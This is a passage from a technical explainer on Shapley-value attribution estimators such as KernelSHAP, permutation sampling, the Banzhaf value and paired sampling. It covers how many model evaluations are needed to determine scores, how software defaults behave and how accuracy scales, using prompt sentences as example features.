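Entry (i, j) of Â is the share of draws that keep both i and j, and its diagonal holds the share that keep each feature. Entry i of b̂ adds up v(z) − v(∅) over the draws that keep i and divides by m. The scores are then

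β̂ = Â⁻¹ (b̂ − c**1**),  where c = (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂ − v(N) + v(∅)) / (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹**1**)

Without the term c**1**, this would be ordinary least squares, whose coefficients need not have the right sum. The extra term corrects the sum while increasing the squared error as little as possible. The formula works only if Â has an inverse, and that depends on how many masks the sample contains and which ones.

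Suppose the sample contains passage 1 alone, passages 1 and 2, and passages 2 and 3, with values of 6, 6 and 18. Ordinary least squares gives 6, 0 and 18, which total 24 instead of 18. The correction subtracts 3, −3 and 6, leaving estimates of 3, 3 and 12, which have the correct total. The estimates differ from 5, 5 and 8 because the regression used only three of the six masks.

Covert and Lee prove that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as m grows, provided v is bounded. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples of a fixed size, so they also derived an unbiased version. It replaces Â with its long-run value, which we can compute exactly because the sampling probabilities are known, and computes only b̂ from the samples. The diagonal entries of this exact matrix are all 1/2, for example, because the kernel keeps each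 feature in half of the draws.

In their tests, the original version had almost no bias, and the unbiased version needed 24 to 36 times as many masks to reach the same error on three datasets and nearly 1,300 times as many on a fourth. If v is additive, the random errors in Â and b̂ match, so the original formula cancels them and returns the exact scores. Replacing Â with the exact matrix makes the estimates worse because the errors in b̂ no longer cancel.

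In the Python library shapiq, users can set the probability of each mask size and turn on paired sampling, which evaluates each mask together with its complement. The SHAP library can add a lasso penalty, which pushes small scores to zero.

### Difference in means and the Banzhaf value

The third estimator keeps each feature with probability p, independently of the others, and compares the average output with and without each feature, so it needs no regression.

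```
repeat m times:
    S ← empty set
    add each feature to S with probability p, independently
    evaluate v(S)
for each feature i:
    score[i] ← average v(S) over the masks that keep i
             − average v(S) over the masks that remove i
```

Because the method keeps or removes each feature independently, the masks that keep i and those that remove it have, on average, the same mix of other features. So the difference between the two groups' average outputs converges to the expected marginal contribution of i to a random set of the other features.

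At p = 1/2, every set of other features is equally likely, so the score converges to

B_i = (1/2^(d−1)) × Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s as a measure of power in weighted voting. It gives every set the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight. With 98 sentences, about 97% of the masks drawn at p = 1/2 keep between 39 and 59 sentences, compared with about 8% of KernelSHAP's draws.

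The interaction terms w(T) from the previous section show when the difference matters. For a general p, the score is

Σ_{T∋i} w(T) × p^(|T|−1)

because the other members of T are all present with probability p^(|T|−1). The Banzhaf value therefore gives each member of T a share of 1/2^(|T|−1), while its share in the Shapley value is 1/|T|. For one feature both shares are 1, and for two features both are 1/2. The Banzhaf and Shapley values therefore agree when v is additive, and also when it has only pairwise interactions. With larger interactions they can differ considerably. If any one of five planted texts is enough to produce an answer, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/16.

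As p approaches 1, nearly all the other features are present and the target approaches the leave-one-out score. As p approaches 0, the target approaches the effect of the feature on its own. The average of the target over p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, because the average of p^(|T|−1) is 1/|T|. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) credits this integral to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who published it in 1972. The table gives the results for the three passages.

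| | p near 0 | p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | p near 1 (leave-one-out) | Average over p (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Passage 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Passage 3 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Sum | 12 | 21 | 12 | 18 |

Only the last column sums to v(N) − v(∅) = 18.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) proves the same link to the Shapley value by drawing p at random. Masks with and without i have to be compared at the same p, and the differences then averaged over p. If we instead drew a new p for each mask and pooled all the masks, those that keep i would tend to have a higher p. They would also keep more of the other features, so i would get some of the credit for those features. For example, if v is additive over two features with effects a_1 and a_2, and p is uniform between 0 and 1, the pooled difference in means for feature 1 converges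 to a_1 + a_2/3 instead of a_1.

Some users choose the Banzhaf value deliberately. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) scored training examples, with v(S) as the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Training is partly random, so v is noisy. When they scored 20 images with five random seeds, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. They prove that among all scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms, with efficiency optional, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most worst-case noise before two clearly distinguishable examples swap ranks. Noise tolerance matters less when the features are parts of a prompt and v is a probability from a fixed model, because repeated evaluations of the same mask give nearly the same number.

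### How many scores each evaluation informs

A random mask keeps some features and removes the rest, so the mask's output belongs to either the "with" group or the "without" group for every feature. The difference in means therefore uses each evaluation d times, once per feature. KernelSHAP also uses each evaluation for all d features, because each sampled mask adds a squared error to a regression that fits all the coefficients together.

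Leave-one-out does not reuse values this way, because v(N∖{i}) appears only in the score of feature i. Leave-one-out compares it only with v(N), and since the two masks differ only in i, the comparison gives no information about any other feature. Permutation sampling lies in between, since each intermediate value is used in two marginal contributions.

With 98 sentences and 970 evaluations, estimating each sentence's value separately gives about five marginal contributions per sentence, and permutation sampling gives ten. The difference in means and KernelSHAP use all 970 outputs for every sentence. Leave-one-out is exact after 98 evaluations, plus one for v(N).

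Reuse depends on the masks as well as the estimator. If we give KernelSHAP only the d leave-one-out masks, it returns the leave-one-out scores plus an equal amount for each feature, so that the scores add up to the required total. For the three passages, scores of 0, 0 and 12 become 2, 2 and 14. The regression can't distinguish the duplicates from an irrelevant passage because none of these masks removes both duplicates.

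Using each evaluation for every score doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. Suppose v is additive and each of the 98 sentences adds 1. A single order gives every score exactly, with 97 evaluations besides v(∅) and v(N). After 1,000 random masks at p = 1/2, the difference in means still has a typical error of about 0.3 per score. By chance, some of the other 97 sentences appear more often in the masks that keep sentence i than in the masks that remove it, which adds part of their effect to i's score.

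Regression corrects for these chance imbalances by estimating all the effects together. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) developed a regression for the Banzhaf value, which weights all masks equally. Over all 2^d masks, every pair of features is balanced, so the regression and the difference in means give identical scores, but on a sample they differ. They compared both estimators with a method that estimates each feature separately, using tree-based models on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features and 20 evaluations per feature. They measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the true scores.

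| Estimator of the Banzhaf value | Median error, range over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.037 to 0.055 |
| Each feature separately | 0.002 to 0.017 |
| Regression with paired sampling | at most 0.0012 |

The difference in means did worst even though it used every evaluation for every feature. Estimating each feature separately uses far fewer outputs per score, but it holds the other features fixed when computing each marginal contribution, so their effects cancel.

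*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern in general. For large samples, the main error of all these reuse methods comes from the part of v that a simple approximation misses. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts no approximation, so all of v contributes to the noise. The difference in means in effect subtracts one constant from the masks with the feature and another from the masks without it. Regression subtracts an additive function, so only the interactions contribute to its error.

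## Why the estimate needs as many evaluations as features

If v is additive, KernelSHAP can find the exact scores from a sample of masks, but with d features it needs at least d + 1 evaluations, counting v(∅) and v(N). With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the evaluations equally well. Leave-one-out also takes d + 1 evaluations, so using fewer evaluations than leave-one-out leaves the Shapley estimate undetermined.

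### The rank condition

For a mask z, the regression predicts v(∅) + zᵀβ, where zᵀβ is the sum of the scores of the features that z keeps. Two different sets of scores, with difference δ, give the same prediction for z if zᵀδ = 0 and have the same total if **1**ᵀδ = 0, where **1** is the vector of ones. If their totals match and zᵀδ = 0 for every sampled mask, both sets fit the evaluations equally well.

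Let M be the matrix whose rows are the m sampled masks followed by a row of ones. A difference δ is undetectable if Mδ = 0. The regression has exactly one solution if and only if M has rank d, which means M has d rows, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

To prove this, suppose first that the rank is below d. Then some nonzero δ satisfies Mδ = 0. Adding any multiple of δ to a best-fitting set of scores changes neither the predictions nor the total, so the new set fits equally well. There are therefore infinitely many solutions.

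Now suppose M has rank d and two sets of scores both have the smallest possible squared error. If their predictions differed on some mask, the average of the two sets would have a smaller error, because the square of the average of two different numbers is less than the average of their squares. So their predictions agree on every mask, and their difference δ satisfies Mδ = 0. Since M has rank d, δ must be 0, so the two sets are the same.

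M must have rank d. It has m + 1 rows, and its rank can't exceed the number of rows, so m must be at least d − 1. The empty and full masks bring the minimum to d + 1 evaluations. The prompt with 98 sentences needs at least 97 sampled masks, or 99 evaluations in total.

M doesn't depend on the values of v or on the regression weights, as long as the weights are positive. A user can therefore check the rank of M before running the model.

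The three-passage example from the previous section needs at least two sampled masks. Suppose we sample only passage 1 alone and passages 1 and 2 together, both of which have a value of 6. The equations are β_1 = 6, β_1 + β_2 = 6 and β_1 + β_2 + β_3 = 18, so the scores are 6, 0 and 12. These are also the marginal contributions when the passages join in the order 1, 2, 3. In general, the d − 1 intermediate masks of any one order determine the regression, which then returns the scores permutation sampling would compute from that order.

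The closed-form solution of Covert and Lee needs one more mask. It inverts the matrix Â, computed from the sampled masks without the row of ones, so the masks alone must have rank d. In the example just given, Â has no inverse even though the constrained regression has a single solution. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) avoids this by building the sum constraint into the equations. It gives each feature an equal share of the total and solves for the deviations from that share, which have d − 1 degrees of freedom.

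A determined estimate can still be inaccurate. The true Shapley values of the three passages are 5, 5 and 8, not 6, 0 and 12. If v can have arbitrary interactions, only the full set of 2^d evaluations guarantees exact values, because every v(S) has a nonzero coefficient in the Shapley formula. The rank condition only ensures that the evaluations determine the scores, rather than the software's method of selecting among equally good fits.

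### An example with four features

Suppose v is additive over four features with true scores 6, 2, 1 and 1, and v(∅) = 0, so v(N) = 10. We sample the masks 1100, 0011 and 1010, whose values are 8, 2 and 7. The scores (5, 3, 2, 0) also fit every evaluation, since 5 + 3 = 8, 2 + 0 = 2, 5 + 2 = 7 and the total is 10. We can add any multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1) to the true scores without changing the fit.

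| t | Scores | 1100 | 0011 | 1010 | 1001 (not sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| −1 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7, 1, 0, 2 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 9, −1, −2, 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

The three masks meet the minimum of d − 1, but they don't determine a single solution. Because 1100 and 0011 add up to 1111, the row of ones is the sum of two other rows, and M has rank 3. To guarantee a single solution, M must have rank d, which is 4 here.

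Some combinations of scores are still determined. The scores of features 1 and 2 sum to 8 and those of features 1 and 3 sum to 7, so feature 2's score must be 1 more than feature 3's. But none of the four individual scores is determined, and the scores of features 2, 3 and 4 can each be positive or negative.

When many solutions fit, software commonly returns the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared scores have the smallest sum. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a matrix operation, computes it. The textbook chapter *Moore-Penrose inverse* gives the general solution as the pseudoinverse solution plus any vector that leaves the fit unchanged. Here the minimum-norm solution is (5, 3, 2, 0), whose squared scores sum to 38, compared with 42 for the true scores. It gives feature 4 a score of 0, as if the model ignored it, and feature 3 a score of 2, although the two features have the same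 effect. The user can't detect the mistake from the fit, because the scores match every evaluation exactly and have the right total.

The minimum-norm solution gives the wrong scores because it favours equal ones. Without any sampled masks, it gives each feature 10/4 = 2.5, and with more masks it moves away from equal shares only as far as the evaluations require. This default is reasonable when the true scores are similar, but people usually compute an attribution to find out whether they are.

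Evaluating the mask 1001 determines t. The prediction is 7 + 2t and the true value is 7, so t must be 0. If we had sampled 1001 instead of 0011 at the start, three masks would have been enough.

Random draws also waste some evaluations this way. When KernelSHAP draws masks for four features from its usual distribution, three draws determine the scores only 47% of the time, four draws 75%, and six draws 95%.

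Some estimators return a single answer even when the masks fail the rank condition, but the evaluations still don't determine the scores. The unbiased version of KernelSHAP, for example, replaces Â with a fixed matrix that always has an inverse. On the masks 1100, 0011 and 1010, it gives scores of about 10.4, 1.9, 3.1 and −5.4. These have the right total, but they predict 12.3 for the mask 1100, whose value is 8. The formula has a single output because it doesn't require the scores to fit the evaluations.

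### The constraints and the total cost

The two constraints reduce the number of masks the regression needs, but each takes one evaluation to set up, so the total number of evaluations is the same with or without them.

| Constraints used | Free coefficients | Endpoints evaluated | Other masks needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | d − 1 | 2 | d − 1 | d + 1 |
| Exact fit to v(∅) only | d | 1 | d | d + 1 |
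| Exact fit to v(N) only | d | 1 | d | d + 1 |
| Neither | d + 1 | 0 | d + 1 | d + 1 |

An additive function has d + 1 coefficients, one for each feature plus the constant β_0, and each evaluation gives one equation. In the last row, the d + 1 masks may include the empty and full masks, but these have no special role.

Leave-one-out belongs in the third row. If we fit v(N) exactly, the equation for any other mask sets v(N) − v(S) equal to the total score of the removed features. Leave-one-out removes one feature per mask, so each equation gives that feature's score directly. In the second row, evaluating each feature on its own also gives its score directly.

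If compute runs out after 50 evaluations on the 98 sentences, leave-one-out has exact scores for 49 sentences and none for the other 49. KernelSHAP returns all 98 scores, but most of them depend on how the software chooses among the possible solutions. The exceptions are mainly sentences that were the only one kept or the only one removed in some mask. About a fifth of the masks KernelSHAP draws keep or remove a single sentence, so 48 sampled masks would determine roughly nine scores.

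Even those nine are not really Shapley estimates, because below the threshold the regression can match independent masks exactly. If a mask removed only one sentence, that sentence gets its leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), and if a mask kept only one sentence, that sentence gets its effect on the empty prompt. The regression starts averaging over different sets of other sentences only when there are more equations than unknowns.

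### Choosing masks adaptively

Choosing each mask based on earlier results doesn't lower the number of evaluations needed to determine all the scores, though it can find a single important feature quickly. For example, a user could remove half of the features, see whether the output changes, and then split whichever half matters more.

Suppose v is additive, with feature i adding a_i, and the user evaluates fewer than d − 1 masks besides the empty and full ones. M then has rank below d, so Mδ = 0 for some nonzero δ. Let v′ be the additive function that has the same value as v on the empty mask but in which feature i adds a_i + δ_i. The two functions agree on every mask the user evaluated. Even if the user chooses each mask based on earlier results, those results are the same under v′ and lead to the same choices. The user must therefore give the same answer for both functions, although their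 true scores differ by δ. Any multiple of δ would also work, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

Choosing the masks at random doesn't help either. Suppose the effects of 98 sentences are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Guessing 0 for every sentence gives an expected total squared error of 98. Each evaluation gives one linear combination of the effects, so it removes at most 1 from this total. After 49 evaluations (v(N) and 48 other masks), the expected error is still at least 98 − 49 = 49, half of the original, whether the user fixed the masks in advance, drew them at random or chose them adaptively.

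Musco and Witter cite a related result for regression when the data don't fit a linear model exactly. To guarantee a squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible, the number of evaluations must grow in proportion to d/ε in the worst case. For a fixed ε, it must therefore grow in proportion to d, no matter how the masks are chosen.

Both arguments allow the effects to take any values. If a user knows in advance that most of the effects are close to zero, fewer evaluations can be enough, because most of the alternative solutions are then implausible.

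### Paired sampling needs 2d evaluations

Paired sampling evaluates masks in complementary pairs. Once the constraints hold, the two masks in a pair test the same sum of scores. The mask z gives the equation

zᵀβ = v(z) − v(∅)

and its complement gives

(**1** − z)ᵀβ = v(**1** − z) − v(∅)

The scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), so we can subtract the second equation from this total to get

zᵀβ = v(N) − v(**1** − z)

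The left-hand side is now the same as for z, so a pair adds at most 1 to the rank of M. In the four-feature example, 1100 and 0011 are a pair. The first gives a total of 8 for features 1 and 2, and the second gives a total of 2 for features 3 and 4. Either total follows from the other because all four features sum to 10.

Paired sampling therefore needs d − 1 pairs, or 2(d − 1) masks, which makes 2d evaluations including the two endpoints. For the 98 sentences, that is 196 evaluations, compared with 99 without pairing. If a user evaluates 98 masks as 49 pairs, the rank is at most 50, so the scores are far from determined even though there are as many masks as features.

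If v is additive, the second evaluation in each pair adds no information. If v has interactions, the two right-hand sides usually differ, and the regression fits their average. With the three passages, keeping only passage 1 gives an estimate of 6 for its score, while the complement gives 18 − 18 = 0, so the pair gives 3. This averaging cancels pairwise interactions, which is why pairing improves accuracy once there are enough pairs.

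### Estimators that average instead of solving equations

The difference in means has no sharp threshold in the number of masks, because it doesn't solve a system of equations. But it is too noisy to be useful until there are roughly as many masks as features, at least when the features have similar effects.

Suppose v is additive and each mask keeps each feature with probability 1/2. The estimate for feature i then equals

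a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j × (share of the masks with i that keep j − share of the masks without i that keep j)

The two shares differ by chance. Each group contains about m/2 masks. The share of m/2 coin flips that come up heads has a variance of (1/4)/(m/2) = 1/(2m), so the difference between two such shares has a variance of 1/m. The imbalances for different features are independent, so their variances add up:

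variance of the estimate for i ≈ (1/m) × Σ_{j≠i} a_j²

If all d features have the same effect a, the variance is (d − 1)a²/m. The typical error is a√((d − 1)/m), which falls below a only when m exceeds d − 1. With 98 equally important sentences and 97 masks, the typical error in each score is as large as the score. Reducing it to a tenth of the score takes about 9,700 masks, whereas the regression gives exact scores with 97 suitable masks.

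When the effects are unequal, the noise in each score depends mainly on the largest other effects. In the four-feature example, feature 1 has a score of 6 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 1)/m = 6/m, so a few masks are enough to detect it. Feature 3 has a score of 1 and a variance of (36 + 4 + 1)/m = 41/m, so the noise falls below the score only after 41 draws. Since there are only 16 different masks, the difference in means would need to evaluate many of them repeatedly to detect feature 3, whereas the regression finds its score exactly with a few evaluations.

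Using averages to estimate the Shapley value itself causes a similar problem. Musco and Witter describe an estimator that splits the Shapley formula into a sum over sets that include feature i and a sum over sets that exclude it, and estimates each sum separately, so every mask can contribute to the scores of all features. But they note that the estimator tends to do badly in practice because the sums have high variance. A score is a small difference between two large averages, so a modest error in either average can exceed the score.

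Permutation sampling has no such noise on an additive function, but it can't estimate a feature's attribution until it has added that feature in at least one ordering. A complete ordering of d features takes d + 1 evaluations.

### What software does near the threshold

By default, the KernelSHAP implementation in the SHAP library evaluates 2d + 2,048 masks. For the 98 sentences, this is 2,244 masks, more than even the threshold for paired sampling. But users can set a lower number, and they have reason to when each evaluation requires running a large language model. SHAP also limits the final fit to ten features by default, a form of sparse estimation that reduces the number of coefficients to solve for.

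Other defaults are much lower, such as the 25 samples in PnPXAI's *KernelShap*, an implementation for neural networks. Those samples can determine the scores of at most 26 features if the empty and full masks are extra, and at most 24 if they are included. By default, each feature is an image segment (a group of neighbouring pixels that look alike), and a detailed image can easily have more than 26 segments. With the default number of samples, the evaluations don't determine the scores for such an image.

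The first version of the R package kernelshap set m to 20√d by default, according to its changelog (ModelOriented, 2025). Because 20√d grows more slowly than d, it falls below d − 1 when there are more than about 400 features. With 1,000 features, the default was only 632. Version 0.2.0, released in September 2022, raised the default to at least 5d, which the developers expected to give more robust results for large d.

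In this package, m is the number of masks in one iteration, not the total number of masks, because the algorithm repeats iterations until the scores converge. Until version 0.3.0, paired sampling also added the complement of each of the m masks. For 1,000 features, the old default of m = 632 therefore gave 1,264 masks per iteration. This is more than the number of features, but the 632 pairs gave at most 632 independent equations, and determining the estimate requires 999.

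Version 0.2.0 also handled the case where the equations have no unique solution. According to the changelog, the required matrix inversion could fail, depending on m and d, and version 0.2.0 replaced it with a pseudoinverse. The code in *utils kernelshap* breaks the matrix down into independent directions, discards those in which the matrix is close to zero, and inverts the rest. The discarded directions are the differences δ that the masks leave undetermined, so the calculation finishes, but the result may be no better than (5, 3, 2, 0) in the four-feature example.

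A few weeks later, version 0.3.0 removed the cause of the problem by evaluating all 2d masks that keep or remove exactly one feature before sampling any masks at random. These 2d masks have rank d on their own, so the regression always has a single solution. The developers also reduced the default number of randomly sampled masks to 2d per iteration, this time including complements. If a user turns off the fixed masks, the default is 8d. The current documentation, *kernelshap*, describes the same mixture of fixed and random masks for more than eight features and exact calculation for eight or fewer. In 2025 the developers dropped the pseudoinverse and returned to solving the equations directly.

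SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a faster and more stable linear solver for KernelSHAP in version 0.44.0, from December 2023. Stability matters when M has rank d but some of its rows are nearly redundant, because small numerical errors can then have large effects on the scores. But no solver can recover the missing information if the rank is below d.

Software for permutation sampling mostly avoids the problem by working through complete orders. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* describes going through each random order forwards and then in reverse. The masks in the reverse order are the complements of those in the forward order, so one cycle contains d − 1 complementary pairs and the two endpoints, exactly the 2d masks that paired sampling needs. The software repeats an endpoint, so the actual number of evaluations is slightly higher, at 2d + 1 in ModelOriented's version and 2(d + 1) in SHAP's,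 which is 198 for the prompt with 98 sentences. An older interface in SHAP runs ten cycles by default.

### Identifiability in causal inference

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available information is consistent with only one value. The scores in this section are identifiable when M has rank d. The word also appears in causal inference, where it concerns a different kind of information, and the two senses are easy to confuse because some Shapley methods involve both.

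*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) studies Shapley values for real-world causes, such as the effects of family income and tutoring on a student's chance of admission. Its v(S) is the expected outcome if someone intervened to set the features in S to given values. This v(S) is identifiable in the causal sense if we can compute it from the distribution of the observed data and a graph of which variables affect which.

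It can be impossible to estimate an effect from the available data. Suppose 70% of tutored students gain admission and 40% of the others do, but tutored students tend to have better-connected parents, and nobody recorded the connections. The data are consistent with a tutoring effect of 30 percentage points and with no effect. More data of the same kind won't distinguish between these possibilities. An experiment that assigned tutoring at random would, and so would records of the parents' connections if nothing else influenced both tutoring and admission.

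Once we can compute v(S) for any mask, we can use the rank condition to check whether the masks evaluated so far determine the scores. If they don't, we can evaluate more. When the features are sentences in a prompt or neurons in a model, we can intervene directly by deleting the sentences or overwriting the neurons, so computing v(S) requires no causal assumptions about the world. The scores then explain the model's output, but they don't show that changing a real student's income would change the chance of admission.

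For causal Shapley values, an analyst has to check both conditions. Previously, the analyst had to test whether v(S) was identifiable for each new set S during the computation, and a single failure could invalidate the whole estimate. Witter and colleagues prove that if the d interventions on single features are identifiable, so are the interventions on all 2^d sets, so the analyst only needs to check those d. These checks use the causal graph and don't evaluate v, so the estimate still needs the d + 1 evaluations.

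The graph can also reduce the number of evaluations needed for exact Shapley values. If feature 1 affects the outcome only through feature 3, fixing feature 1 makes no difference once feature 3 is fixed. Many masks therefore have the same value, and each group of masks with the same value needs only one evaluation. Witter and colleagues report that, when every feature can affect the outcome, the number of groups ranges from d to 2^d, depending on the graph. Their method is exact once it has evaluated one mask from each group, so even in the best case the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of features.

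## How accurate the estimate is once it is determined

KernelSHAP has a single solution once the user has evaluated d − 1 suitable masks besides the empty and full ones. If v is additive, this solution is exact, because only the true scores fit every evaluation. If features interact, the solution depends on which masks the user evaluated.

### Interactions as noise

In the three-passage example, v is 0 without the fact, 6 with it, and 18 with both the fact and passage 3. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 8. Of the 15 ways to choose two of the six intermediate masks, 12 determine the scores, and the table shows five of those.

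| Passages kept in the two masks | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1; 2 | 6, 6, 6 |
| 1; 1 and 2 | 6, 0, 12 |
| 1; 3 | 6, 12, 0 |
| 3; 2 and 3 | 0, 18, 0 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 18 |

The 12 choices give eight different sets of scores, with passage 3's score ranging from 0 to 18. The scores average 5, 5 and 8 over all 12 choices, but none of the eight sets has those values.

The error comes from r in the decomposition v(S) = u(S) + r(S), where u is the additive function whose coefficients are the Shapley values and r is the remainder. The regression is linear in the values it fits, so the scores for v are the scores for u plus the scores for r. The scores for u are exactly the Shapley values, so the scores for r are the error. For the first row of the table, r is 1 on both masks, so the regression adds 1 to the scores of passages 1 and 2 and subtracts 2 from the score of passage 3 to keep the total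 at 18.

Over all 2^d masks with the kernel weights, the scores for r are zero. In a sample they usually aren't, so r acts like measurement error in an ordinary regression. But r is the same every time we evaluate the same mask, so repeating a mask doesn't average it out, and only new masks reduce the error.

### Two fixed sets of masks

Fitted to the d leave-one-out masks only, the regression returns the leave-one-out scores plus a constant. This is because the scores must sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the prediction for the mask without feature i is v(N) − β_i. The actual value is v(N) − ℓ_i. All d masks have the same kernel weight, so the regression minimises

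Σ (β_i − ℓ_i)²  subject to  Σ β_i = v(N) − v(∅)

The smallest change that corrects the total is an equal change to every score:

β_i = ℓ_i + c,  where c = [v(N) − v(∅) − Σ ℓ_j] / d

The constant added to every leave-one-out score changes neither the ranking of the features nor the gaps between them. Suppose a prompt has 100 passages, and the output is 1 if at least one of five particular passages is present and 0 otherwise. Every leave-one-out score is 0, so the regression gives all 100 passages a score of 0.01. The Shapley values are 0.2 for each of the five and 0 for the other 95.

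We can improve on this by adding the d masks that keep a single feature, for a total of 2d + 2 evaluations with the endpoints. Let f_i = v({i}) − v(∅) be the contribution of feature i when it comes first. The new masks have the same kernel weight as the leave-one-out masks, so for each feature the regression now adds (β_i − f_i)² to (β_i − ℓ_i)². The sum of the two squares is smallest halfway between f_i and ℓ_i, and the constraint again shifts all scores equally:

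β_i = (f_i + ℓ_i)/2 + c

The score is therefore the average of the feature's first-in and last-in contributions, plus a constant.

Feature i's first-in contribution contains none of the interaction terms w(T) that involve i, and its last-in contribution contains all of them in full, so the average of the two gives i half of each term. Half is the Shapley share when the interaction is between two features. So if no interaction involves more than two features, the averages already have the right total, c is 0 and the scores are exact.

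For interactions among three or more features, half is too much. For example, let v equal 1 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, and add a fourth feature that has no effect on v.

| Feature | First in | Last in | Average | After the correction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |

The averages sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so the constraint subtracts 0.125 from every score, including that of feature 4, which never changes the output. A user would conclude that feature 4 lowers the output, even though the scheme has used 10 of the 16 possible evaluations.

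If the only interaction among d features has size 1 and involves t of them, the scheme gives each of those t features a score of 1/2 − (t − 2)/(2d) and every other feature −(t − 2)/(2d). The correct scores are 1/t and 0. With d = 98 and t = 3, the irrelevant features get −0.005 instead of 0, and the three that matter get 0.495 each instead of 0.333. Adding more irrelevant features reduces the error on each of them but increases the error on the three that matter.

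### Why pairing helps

The 2d intermediate masks in this scheme form complementary pairs, since the complement of a single-feature mask is a leave-one-out mask. It follows from the Shapley formula that any set of such pairs that determines the scores gives them exactly when features interact at most in pairs.

In that formula, v(S) has the coefficient 1/(s × C(d,s)) in the score of each feature that S keeps. The complement, S^c, removes those features, and v(S^c) has the same coefficient with a minus sign. The Shapley values therefore depend only on the differences v(S) − v(S^c). Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split v into two parts accordingly:

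v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(S^c)] / 2  and  v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(S^c)] / 2

The even part doesn't affect the Shapley values, but it adds noise to a regression on unpaired masks, because a sampled mask usually appears without its complement. A regression on pairs depends on each pair only through v(S) − v(S^c), so the even part cancels.

Suppose features i and j have an interaction that adds w to the value when both are kept. It contributes w to v(S) − v(S^c) if S keeps both features, −w if S removes both, and 0 if S keeps just one. This contribution equals w(z_i + z_j − 1), where z_i is 1 if S keeps i and 0 otherwise. That function is additive, so the regression fits it exactly. A three-way interaction contributes w if S keeps all three features, −w if S removes all three, and 0 otherwise. No additive function has these values, so some noise remains.

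*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) credits Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) with the proof that paired KernelSHAP is exact for pairwise interactions, and proves a more general result. For any v, paired KernelSHAP returns the same scores as a regression on the same masks that also has a coefficient for every pair of features. With 98 sentences, pairing avoids fitting 4,753 extra coefficients. The paper on odd and even parts extends this result to higher orders. If k is odd, a paired regression with interactions of up to k features gives the same scores as one with interactions of up to k + 1.

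A pair takes two evaluations but provides only one independent equation. For large samples, the squared error of m unpaired masks is proportional to (odd noise + even noise)/m, where the odd noise is the part of v_odd that no additive function fits. The squared error of m/2 pairs is proportional to 2 × odd noise/m. Pairing therefore reduces the error only if the even noise is larger than the odd noise. This is plausible in practice because pairwise interactions contribute only even noise.

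Experiments support this. In tests by Covert and Lee on four datasets, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairing as with it, and about 9 times as many on average. Their pseudocode counts a pair as one sample, so the saving in evaluations may be only half as large. Musco and Witter gave both versions the same number of evaluations, ten per feature, on eight datasets, and pairing reduced KernelSHAP's average squared error by a factor of 4.5 to 44. By the formula above, the smallest factor, 4.5, means there was eight times as much even noise as odd noise.

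Covert and Lee also proved that pairing reduces the variance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP if v meets a certain condition. Without such a condition, pairing can increase the variance. If v(S^c) = −v(S) for every mask, the second evaluation in each pair adds no information, so pairing doubles the variance for the same number of evaluations.

### How the error falls with the number of masks

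Since KernelSHAP has almost no bias, nearly all of its error is variance, the spread of the estimates around their average. Covert and Lee prove that the variance of the unbiased version falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of masks. They couldn't prove this for ordinary KernelSHAP, but they found that its variance multiplied by m stayed roughly constant as m grew. The typical error of a score is therefore proportional to 1/√m, and halving it takes four times as many masks.

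The user can estimate the error by splitting the masks into batches, computing a separate set of scores from each, and measuring how much each score varies between batches. If each batch has b masks, the variance of a score computed from all m masks is about b/m times its variance between batches. For example, if a sentence's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across ten batches of 500 masks, the score from all 5,000 masks has a standard error of 0.02/√10, or about 0.006. The batches reuse evaluations the user needs anyway, so the only extra work is solving ten more regressions.

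Each batch has to determine the scores by itself, so with 98 sentences it needs at least 97 masks.

Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, such as 1%. The 1/m rule can also be used to predict when this will happen. If the largest standard error is 3% of the gap after 2,000 masks, reaching 1% takes about nine times as many masks, or 18,000. In their experiments, these forecasts were too high at first but became more accurate as the number of samples grew.

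### Leverage SHAP

The 1/m rule gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but not its initial size. Musco and Witter address this with Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that has a different sampling distribution and a guarantee for finite samples.

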